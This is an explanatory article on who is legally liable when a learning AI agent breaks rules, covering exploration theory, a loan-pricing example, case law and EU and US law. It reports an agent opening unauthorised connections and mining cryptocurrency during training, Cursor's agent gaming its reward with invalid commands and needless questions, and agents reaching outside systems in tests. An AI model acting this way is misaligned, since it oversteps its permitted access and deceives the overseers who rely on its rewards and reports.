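# Who answers for rule violations an AI agent commits while still learning

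## What it means for an AI agent to break a rule while learning

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers to customers or using software, to pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Some of the actions it tries may be unlawful. A pricing agent may charge more than the law allows, or a coding agent may enter a computer without permission, while the firm behind it still considers the product unfinished.

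The law has long dealt with unfinished products and with trainees, but a learning agent does not closely resemble either. Its behaviour can keep changing after it leaves its maker, and the firm that runs it may have chosen a software setting for how often it does something nobody has checked. Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about who should answer when that choice leads to a violation. Some would hold whoever builds or runs the agent fully liable, while others think learned behaviour leaves nobody clearly to blame. Other proposals would spare supervised tests from fines, suspend rules during a trial, or stop agents from learning in live use. All of these positions rely on technical claims about when an agent's behaviour changes and why it crosses a limit.

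### When the model changes and when it does not

An agent can break a rule before anyone considers it finished in four situations. The model itself changes in three of them.

| Situation | Does the model change? | Who bears the consequences of its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Yes | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Often only the people who rate its outputs |
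| Evaluation before release | No | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds |
| Online learning in a live environment | Yes | Customers, patients, trading partners, strangers |

In simulation, developers let the model act in a software copy of the world, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch of attempts. An agent that overcharges a simulated borrower has wronged nobody, but simulations run on real machines, which the agent can misuse. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, a coding agent called ROME opened unauthorised outside connections and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though no prompt had asked for either. Other teams deliberately train agents on live software. In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), the agent practises on virtual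 iOS devices running live apps, with a language model standing in for the user.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task, often by a firm that did not build it. In one common form, people compare pairs of the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit their preferences, so people routinely see outputs from unfinished versions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers may inspect or even deploy these intermediate versions, and that some methods create deliberately altered versions only to collect feedback on them. Any of these versions may behave worse than the final model.

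Before release, testers give the model tasks and record what it does. Its weights stay fixed during this evaluation, so strictly speaking it is not learning. It can still act on other people's systems if the test is badly isolated, as incidents in 2026 showed. An exemption for systems "in training" might therefore not cover the tests that a lawmaker had most in mind.

Online learning means updating a system from the results of its own actions while it is in use. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's state as its weights and a persistent store of memories and skills, and an update can alter one or both. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) also notes that an agent can get better at its job without a new model. For example, an agent that saves a note about which customers accept a higher fee will behave differently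 tomorrow with the same weights, and a regulator who compared only the weights would miss the change.

### Agents that learn from live use

The best-documented current case comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and computes new weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no significant regression appears. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may use different versions in the morning and evening. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

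The same cycle taught Composer behaviors its makers did not want. At first they discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught that drift through monitoring and changed the reward. These behaviors hurt nobody, but the mechanism is general. Training improves whatever the firm records, so it does not penalize the agent for a breach of the law that leaves no trace in the record.

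Cursor had already used the approach on Tab, its code-completion model, and reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next step. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a public model that imitates a computer's screen. Its developers gathered 746 recorded sequences from real users over 14 days and kept uploading improved versions to the live site during training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) discusses health apps that learn when to prompt a patient. These apps have little room to explore because people who receive badly judged prompts delete them.

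There is little evidence from outside software. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few cases that met its standard for real production use, because many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. The cases that met the standard confine learning to a narrow component. In Meta's advertising system, for instance, the learner tunes the settings of an existing bidding program, and only the tuned program goes live. Personal assistants that retrain overnight are at an even earlier stage. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) turns each day's interactions into new weights while the user is idle, but its test covered one invented user over four days, with simulated services.

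An agent can sometimes learn from live use without exploring on live users. Tan and colleagues let their agent make one real attempt at each task and receive one piece of feedback. The agent then makes further attempts in isolated copies of the saved workspace and grades them itself, using the feedback from the real attempt as a guide. This works for spreadsheets and code because a computer can copy them, but it would not work for a borrower, who cannot be copied.

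### Why exploration crosses limits

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn from them. In the simplest scheme, the agent keeps an estimate of the reward from each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks at random from the full list, observes the result and revises its estimate for that action. Without the random picks, it would settle on the first action that worked tolerably and never discover a better one.

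The agent's random picks come from everything the software permits. If the software permits something the law forbids, the agent will eventually do it, and it has no other way to find the legal limit. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the field's fundamental obstacle as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In their example, an agent faces two unmarked actions, one with unlimited benefit and one with unlimited harm, and can only guess which is which. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) likewise concludes that an agent cannot explore any unknown constrained problem without violations unless something more is assumed. The obstacle disappears if the designer gives the agent the limit beforehand.

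Legal limits are hard to learn by trial and error because breaking them can be rewarded. A robot that walks into a wall gets an immediate signal, but a lending agent that overcharges gets paid. Unless someone programs in a penalty for the violation, the agent will record a successful transaction and make more offers like it. Experience alone does not fix this. In the small maze-like worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without safety restrictions reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

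### What theory guarantees, and on what conditions

Researchers usually study the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An agent moves through a series of situations and picks an action in each. The action brings a reward and a cost, and influences which situation comes next. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget B:

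$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B$$

Here r is the reward and c is the cost at each step. Because the constraint applies to a total, a low-cost step can offset a high-cost one. This suits some problems, such as the drone example in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), where the drone may briefly draw a lot of power as long as it does not drain the battery. But it suits most legal rules badly. A lender, for example, may not overcharge one customer because it undercharged another.

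A stricter measure appears in Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. It sets a limit τ on the cost of every single step and adds up the excesses, with no credit for steps below the limit. Over T steps the cumulative violation is

$$V(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; c_t - \tau)$$

If an unlawful act costs 1, a lawful act costs 0 and τ is 0, then V(T) is simply the number of unlawful acts.

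Whether an agent's total violations can stay at zero depends on what it knows at the start. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent given a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, learn without any violations. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, it will commit some violations, and the best one can do is bound them. Later work has mostly improved these guarantees.

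Before each episode, meaning one complete run of the task, the algorithm in Zuo and Stradi's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) chooses at random between the safe starting policy and a promising but untested one. It sets the probabilities so that the expected cost stays under the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs at most 6 and the untested one might cost 14. The safe policy must then run at least half the time. If the safe policy costs 9, leaving a margin of only 1, it must run at least four times in five, which slows learning. The algorithm first searches for a policy with a wider margin and then explores from there. Zuo and Stradi also prove that a narrow starting margin slows learning for any safe method.

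A lawyer would notice that in half the episodes the agent runs a policy whose true cost may be 14. The guarantee of "zero violation" holds only for the average over the coin toss, so it would be little comfort to a customer who met the agent in one of those episodes.

Other methods switch to the safe policy when they need it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe a method that adds the cost already incurred to a worst-case forecast of future cost, and switches to a cautious policy when the sum reaches the budget. They tested it on physical hardware as well as in simulation. Chen and colleagues extend the guarantee to fine-tuning on human preferences, and to every version of the model shown to a person during training. They too assume a starting model that meets every limit by a margin. In their experiments, the method never exceeded its limits.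 A standard method exceeded them repeatedly but came closer to the best attainable reward. Their method can also require much more human labour. Under their bound, halving the tolerated shortfall from the best policy can multiply the number of human judgements by up to 256.

The guarantees weaken when no safe policy is known. Zuo and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative violation that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes therefore allow about twice as much total violation, so the allowed rate per episode falls. Doing nothing is sometimes a safe fallback, but Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened, and that it has no safe way to start if every case it meets is very unfamiliar.

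All these guarantees hold with high probability, depend on assumptions about how the world behaves, and cover only the outcomes the designer chose to limit. They are still useful to a court or regulator because they indicate what a careful developer could have done. They also make it hard for a firm to claim that violations were a surprise if it released an exploring agent with neither a programmed limit nor a tested fallback.

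### A lending agent

Suppose a lender uses an agent to set the terms of small loans. The agent makes 10,000 offers and explores on 2% of them, which gives 200 exploratory offers. A quarter of the offer types it tries break a legal cap on charges. The expected number of unlawful offers is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 50$$

If every offer has the same independent chance of being an unlawful experiment, the number of unlawful offers will fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of runs. The chance of none is negligible. Anyone who knows the settings can predict roughly how many unlawful offers there will be, but not which customers will receive them.

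The figure of 50 assumes that the other 9,800 offers are lawful, which may not remain true. Overpriced loans that customers accept are profitable, so an agent rewarded for profit will begin to choose them deliberately. If it comes to prefer an unlawful type for 5% of its ordinary offers, that adds 490 violations, nearly ten times the number from exploration.

Britain has a cap of this kind. The rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) forbids firms to enter into agreements for high-cost short-term credit whose charges exceed, or could exceed, 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day. On £200 borrowed for 30 days, that comes to £48. A firm breaches the cap when it enters into the agreement, so an offer that the customer ignores does not break this particular rule. If 20 of the 50 customers accept, the lender has 20 unlawful agreements.

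The lender could instead build the cap in as a hard constraint. Before the agent chooses, a separate piece of code calculates the charges for each possible offer and removes those above the cap. Engineers call this an action mask or a shield. The agent still explores on 200 offers, but it draws them all from the lawful three-quarters of the list, so the expected number of unlawful offers falls from 50 to zero. The lender loses only the chance to learn how customers respond to unlawful terms.

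A penalty in the reward would not achieve this. The agent would still have to make unlawful offers to learn that they are penalized, and it might keep making them if the profit outweighed the penalty.

The mask can block only the violations it was built to recognize. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often depend on a model of the environment, a predefined safe set or an outside supervisor. The British cap also counts charges under connected agreements, so a mask that overlooked a linked fee would let unlawful offers through in ordinary operation as well as in exploration. A cap is an easy case because a computer can check a number before the offer goes out. Much of consumer law depends on whether a practice was fair or reasonable, which nobody can fully reduce to a list of permitted actions.

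### Ways of answering, and who might answer

The 20 unlawful agreements could bring four kinds of consequence:

- A regulator can impose an administrative fine, which goes to the state and need bear no relation to what customers lost.
- Borrowers can claim damages. This is civil liability, the duty to compensate someone who has been harmed, and it usually depends on carelessness or the breach of a duty. Under strict liability the claimant need not prove carelessness.
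- Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct amounts to a crime. Serious offences generally require intention, knowledge or recklessness, so the inquiry would turn from the agent's random pick to the people who chose the exploration rate and what they knew.
- The regulator can restrict or withdraw the lender's licence, which may hurt far more than any fine.

Contract law may also provide a remedy automatically. Under the FCA rules, a lender cannot enforce the part of an agreement that exceeds the cap. If each of the 20 customers agreed to pay £60 where the cap allowed £48, the lender loses its claim to £12 from each, or £240 altogether. A lender might accept that loss in return for what it learned about the market. Compensation alone would do little to discourage this sort of exploration, so much of the dispute about learning agents is about fines and licences.

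One set of facts can support several legal claims. Debt Camel, a British website about debt, summarises a case in which borrowers relied on breaches of the FCA's lending rules, on negligence for psychiatric injury to one of them, and on the unfairness of the whole relationship between lender and borrower. A mask for the 0.8% cap would help with part of the first claim but do almost nothing about the others.

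Several parties could answer for a violation. The model maker built the general-purpose model. A fine-tuner adapted it to lending and perhaps wrote the exploration routine. The deployer, here the lender, runs the agent in its business and enters into the loans. A human supervisor, perhaps a credit officer, is supposed to watch the agent. One firm can fill several of these roles. The EU AI Act divides the roles differently. Its "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Its "deployer" uses a system under its own authority in a professional activity. A fine-tuner that sells the lending agent under its own brand could therefore be the agent's provider even if it didn't build the underlying model.

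The British cap clearly binds the lender, as the firm that enters into the agreement. It is less clear whether the lender can pass the loss back to its suppliers. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, ask who is best able to prevent the harm and what a reasonable duty of care requires. In the example, who could best have prevented the harm depends on who controlled the list of permitted offers. If the fine-tuner locked the list and left out the cap, the lender may have had no practical means of adding it. If the lender set the list and the 2% rate itself, it is difficult to see what the model maker should have done differently. Online learning makes responsibility even harder to assign, because after some months of updates the lender's own customers have partly shaped the agent.

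How much a supervisor can check also depends on the design. At a minute each, checking 10,000 offers takes about 167 hours, and nobody will do it properly. Checking only the 200 exploratory offers takes under three and a half hours, but the software must mark them as exploratory before they go out. If a firm names a supervisor without providing such a tool, the supervisor is mainly there to take the blame. Even with the tool, checking only exploratory offers would not catch an agent that had already learned to overcharge in its ordinary ones.

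Firms can sometimes run a trial of this kind openly in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new product for a limited time, sometimes with relief from rules or penalties. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, unlike a test environment, which is an isolated computer system for trying out a model. The FCA opened the first such scheme in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Relief from a penalty does not by itself cancel a customer's claim. Buscemi and colleagues read the EU's version for AI as leaving liability for supervised tests in real conditions with the provider.

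## The view that whoever builds or runs the agent answers in full

The simplest rule would make the firm that built or runs an agent pay for the harm the agent does, even if the agent is still learning. English judges applied much the same rule to human learners long before AI agents existed.

### Learner drivers and junior doctors

Mrs Weston was learning to drive when she mounted a kerb and hit a lamp post. Her instructor, Mr Nettleship, broke a kneecap and sued her. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held her to the standard that qualified drivers owe to passengers and other road users. *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, a Hong Kong Polytechnic University teaching page, gives Lord Denning's reason that a single standard "eliminates the personal equation", so a court need not work out how much skill a particular driver had. Denning also reasoned that because the law required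 drivers to carry insurance, the loss would fall on an insurer rather than on a beginner who was hardly to blame.

Nettleship knew that his pupil was a beginner, but he could still sue. Knowing about a risk, or even being willing to run it, does not defeat a claim unless the injured person agreed to waive the claim. Nettleship recovered only half his damages because he had shared control of the car, as vLex's report of *Hinkson v Holder* confirms. Australian courts lowered the standard of care where the injured passenger knew the driver was unskilled and had volunteered to supervise, until the High Court of Australia abandoned that exception in 2008.

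Medicine is a harder case, because doctors cannot learn everything before they treat patients. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. This made the oxygen readings misleading, so staff gave the baby too much oxygen, and he became nearly blind. The Court of Appeal judged the doctors by the posts they filled. *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) explains that this test ignores the individual's experience. *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988* (PolyU) says a hospital may also be directly liable if it fails to provide sufficiently skilled doctors.

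The junior doctor himself was not negligent, because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work and the colleague missed the mistake. The House of Lords later overturned the award because nobody had proved that the excess oxygen caused the blindness. The standard of care still applied, and Levy notes in *Wilsher revisited* that a later case distinguished core skills, such as taking a patient's history, that every doctor should have.

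### How far the reasons carry over to machines

The victim's side of the argument carries over easily, since an overcharged borrower loses just as much if the lender's agent was exploring. The argument from certainty also carries over, and may be stronger. A court that made allowance for inexperience would have to decide how experienced the agent was. An agent that retrains every few hours, as Cursor's does, has no equivalent of a driving test to help settle that.

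Denning's point about insurance is weaker for AI agents because most firms that run them have no comparable duty to insure. If the firm cannot pay, the victim bears the loss.

*Wilsher* is the closer parallel in one respect, because nobody can sue the agent and the court has to look at whoever gave it the job. A lender that lets an agent set loan terms has put it in a loan officer's post, and checking a price against a legal cap is among the most basic skills that post requires. The lender also has less excuse than a hospital. Junior doctors have to practise on patients at some stage, but the lender could have programmed the cap before the first offer went out. The lender also chose to have the agent act at random 2% of the time, whereas Mrs Weston did not choose to steer badly.

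Even so, these cases remove an excuse but don't create strict liability. Someone can drive competently, still injure a person, and owe nothing. It is also difficult to compare an agent to a competent human when the agent does something no human does, such as pricing 10,000 loans individually in an afternoon. A court would then have to ask what a careful developer would have done, which brings back the technical arguments that a single standard was supposed to avoid.

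The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes this passage in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It comes from *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues prepared for the taskforce. The statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to *AI liability clarified?* (2026). A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

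A firm that lets its agent explore at random will struggle to argue that a violation was unforeseeable. The test is whether the firm could foresee the kind of act, not the particular victim, and the lender's own settings gave it reason to expect unlawful offers. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has a stronger defence, because the taskforce thinks such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain.

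### The economic argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, observes that AI developers create risks that other people bear. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability does this better than detailed regulation, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do.

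Learning in live use makes the imbalance worse. The lender keeps what the agent learns about customers, while the customers who received the unlawful offers bear much of the harm caused by that learning.

Ordinary negligence law corrects this only in part. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released an unfinished agent to the public at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it ran the tests, so it has to weigh the decision to release and has a reason to invent precautions that no industry standard yet requires.

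A negligence standard can even discourage testing. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* points out that a firm that finds a risk and releases its model anyway has created evidence against itself, which makes a firm that never looked for risks safer in court. Strict liability removes that advantage, because the victim no longer has to prove what the firm knew.

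American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts to add frontier AI development. That category would not easily cover a loan-pricing agent, but other arguments for strict liability apply to ordinary agents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the argument that a party should be strictly liable if it imposes far more risk on others than they impose on it. Borrowers impose no comparable risk on a lender's software. Trout also cites a proposal to treat autonomous models like employees, whose employer answers for what they do at work.

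Supporters of full liability disagree about who should be liable first. Trout argues that developers should bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because operators can then prevent less. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever deploys the model would answer for its acts. Both proposals would hold the party best able to prevent the harm responsible, though that party will vary, as the lending example showed.

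Paying compensation may still not be enough to deter a firm. Let *b* be the firm's benefit from an experiment, *h* the expected harm to others and *p* the share of that harm the firm actually ends up paying for. A firm that cares only about profit will run the experiment when

$$b > p \times h$$

If only the firm and its victims are affected, the experiment is worthwhile only when *b* exceeds *h*. Suppose only two of the 20 overcharged borrowers notice and get their money back. Then *p* is 0.1 and the lender pays back £24 of the £240 overcharge. Damages would have to be ten times as high for the lender to take the full £240 into account.

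Weil uses similar reasoning for harm too large for anyone to pay for. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which would be divided among the victims as a further $20 million each in punitive damages. Weil's original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

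Weil concedes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that judges dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In a reply, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout doubts that firms would learn much from such awards, because courts and juries would have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. This problem is serious for catastrophes but much less so for loans, where anyone can count the overcharges.

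The forum post goes further than Weil and would extend no-fault responsibility to crimes, treating the AI system's apparent intent as the company's. Commenters objected that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills if the dog bites someone, but should not be punished as if the owner had bitten them. The economic argument supports their objection because it concerns who should bear a cost and gives no reason to treat an innocent person as guilty.

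### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has put part of this view into law. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The section has no exception for a system that was still learning.

Legislators were acting mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

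The law firm Baker Botts calls the California provision "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation, so a plaintiff who sues in negligence must still prove carelessness. A defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would exclude such evidence, and the Senate amended it in September 2025 to make clear that it does not.

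A firm therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent did it, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent learning to do it. In practice the two arguments may sound alike. The argument that nobody could have foreseen the violation should fail when it came from random exploration, because the firm's own settings made it predictable. The argument is more plausible when the agent has learned a habit, as Cursor's agent did when it began asking needless questions to avoid a penalty. Even then it should work only once, because a firm that has seen the habit can foresee it.

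The provision also leaves open how to divide liability among several firms, none of which may blame the AI. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan imagines one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Srinivasan proposes a compulsory log of every handoff, and suggests presuming that the maker of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible as one way to allocate liability.

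### Europe's rules for products that keep learning

The European Union has gone further than California by imposing strict liability, though only for certain kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that firms first sell or use commercially after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

Directives generally bind private firms only through national legislation, and some countries are late. In summer 2026 the law firm Reed Smith found no public progress on passing that legislation in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain (*EU Product Liability Directive*). Victims there may have to rely on older national rules for a while.

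Under the European Union's Directive, software counts as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does a firm that builds software for its own use. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove carelessness. A free pilot can count as commercial use, and no contract with the injured person can exclude liability. According to the preamble, warning people that the system is experimental does not make an unsafe product safe.

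Four provisions matter most for an agent that learns:

- **Ability to learn.** Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.
- **Continuing control.** A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else.
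- **Later defects.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. The preamble expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms.
- **Development risk.** A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the manufacturer itself knew, and it covers the whole period of control.

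Suppose a delivery robot learns after its sale to cut across a pavement, and injures a pedestrian. Its maker cannot defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because the maker still controls the software. If the machine learning is too complex for the pedestrian to prove a defect, it may be enough to show that one is likely. The court must then presume a defect unless the maker rebuts the presumption. The court must also presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

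The maker's best remaining defence is development risk, the claim that science had no way of discovering the problem. A maker could hardly claim this about random exploration, because researchers have published proofs that an agent cannot find an unknown limit without risking violations. The defence might still cover an odd strategy that emerged from training, but it would weaken with time, because a maker that keeps control of the agent has to keep up with the science. Countries may also keep existing rules that deny the defence, or deny it for specific types of product when the public interest justifies it.

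Learning can turn an agent into a new product. The preamble treats a substantial modification caused by continuous learning as a new release on the date it happens, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims and could arguably bring an agent first sold in 2025 under the new rules. Where no product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the hazard and the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee the change in performance, purpose or type. A manufacturer could therefore keep a modification from counting as substantial by predicting what its agent might learn, but it would then struggle to claim that nobody could have known. If a customer makes a substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control and puts the result into service, the customer also counts as a manufacturer.

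The one exception for systems still under development is that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. This could matter a great deal for harm during internal tests.

### Proposals that would go further

Under the Directive, victims can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, the harms that lending and hiring agents are most likely to cause. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

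Calls to revive it grew in 2026 after AI agents reportedly reached outside organisations' systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Other members, including Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, have also spoken of gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the EU AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act may be enough for prevention, but it relies mainly on duties and fines, which do not compensate people who are harmed.

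In the United States, a victim may first have to persuade a court that software is a product. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, reports that American courts have usually treated standalone code as a service, outside product liability. The proposed AI LEAD Act would change this. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, according to Hawley's office. It will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in January 2027.

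The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can recover from the deployer, who can then try to recover from the developer. For an agent that learns in use, liability would depend largely on whether retraining it on live customers counts as a substantial modification.

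### Useful trials and small firms

The main objection to full liability is that it would prevent worthwhile trials. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) argues against classifying all AI as dangerous and imposing strict liability on all of it, and argues that any such standard should account for the technology's benefits.

Weil replies that a firm facing full liability will give up a trial only when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, which is what society should want. This is true if the firm receives the whole benefit, but it often does not. Suppose a trial would produce £100,000 of benefits and £60,000 of expected harm, but competitors would copy the results and leave the firm with only £40,000 of the benefits. The trial is worth running, yet a fully liable firm would expect to lose £20,000 on it. Weil proposes subsidising the firm and leaving liability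 unchanged. This is sound in principle because it does not make the people who are harmed bear the losses for everyone else's benefit, but it needs a government willing to identify and fund such trials.

The objection is weakest where the rule is clear. A lender that blocks offers above the cap can go on experimenting with lawful ones, so liability deters only the unlawful part of the trial. The objection is stronger where legality depends on a vague standard such as fairness. A cautious firm would then avoid lawful offers that merely look risky, and customers might lose good products.

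Full liability may also favour rich firms, because a large company can absorb a loss that might bankrupt a start-up. But the start-up's victims have a stronger complaint than the start-up does, since a firm with £100,000 in assets that causes £1 million of harm pays at most a tenth of it. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would protect victims and spread the cost, and an insurer might insist on precautions that an optimistic founder would skip. New firms would still be at some disadvantage, since they would probably pay more for cover without a track record. Weil accepts that a firm that can neither buy insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself should not deploy.

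The European Directive helps small firms without reducing what victims receive. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software component can agree not to recover its losses from that firm. The injured person can still claim in full from either company.

### The 50 unlawful loan offers

Of the 50 customers who received unlawful offers, only the 20 who accepted have lost anything. In Britain, they can sue the lender for losses caused by a breach of the FCA's lending rules, and they could recover £12 each even though the agent was still learning.

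If California had the same cap, the lender could not argue that its agent acted autonomously. It could still try to show that the violations were unforeseeable, but its own exploration rate would weaken that argument. If a fine-tuner had left out the cap, the lender would do better to blame the fine-tuner.

The European Directive is the strictest of these regimes and deals with learning more thoroughly than the others, but it would not compensate the borrowers for the overcharge, because that is a purely financial loss. They would need a different claim under national law.

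Full liability would matter more if the agent came to prefer unlawful offers. In the earlier example, it made another 490 of these in ordinary operation, for a total of 540. If customers accepted them at the same rate, 216 would overpay by a total of £2,592. A rule that excused exploration would still leave the lender answerable for most of that sum, but the two sides would have to argue over which offers were experiments. Under full liability, they would only have to count the overcharged customers.

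## The view that learned behaviour leaves no one clearly to blame

A rule can make a firm pay for its agent's mistakes even if nobody did anything wrong. But blame, most criminal convictions and ordinary negligence claims depend on what some person chose, knew or should have known. Some philosophers and lawyers think a learning machine may do harm that no person chose or could have foreseen, leaving a "responsibility gap" in which no person meets the conditions for blame.

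### Matthias's argument

The idea goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody always has that control. An operator who follows the manual answers for the results, and the maker answers if the machine departs from the manual.
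3. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or prevent a particular act.
4. Nobody can therefore be justly blamed for that act.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the best possible average waiting time, but could not have predicted this particular delay. The lift learns by making such errors, so they are not defects in the usual sense, and Matthias writes that the designer "must explicitly permit them".

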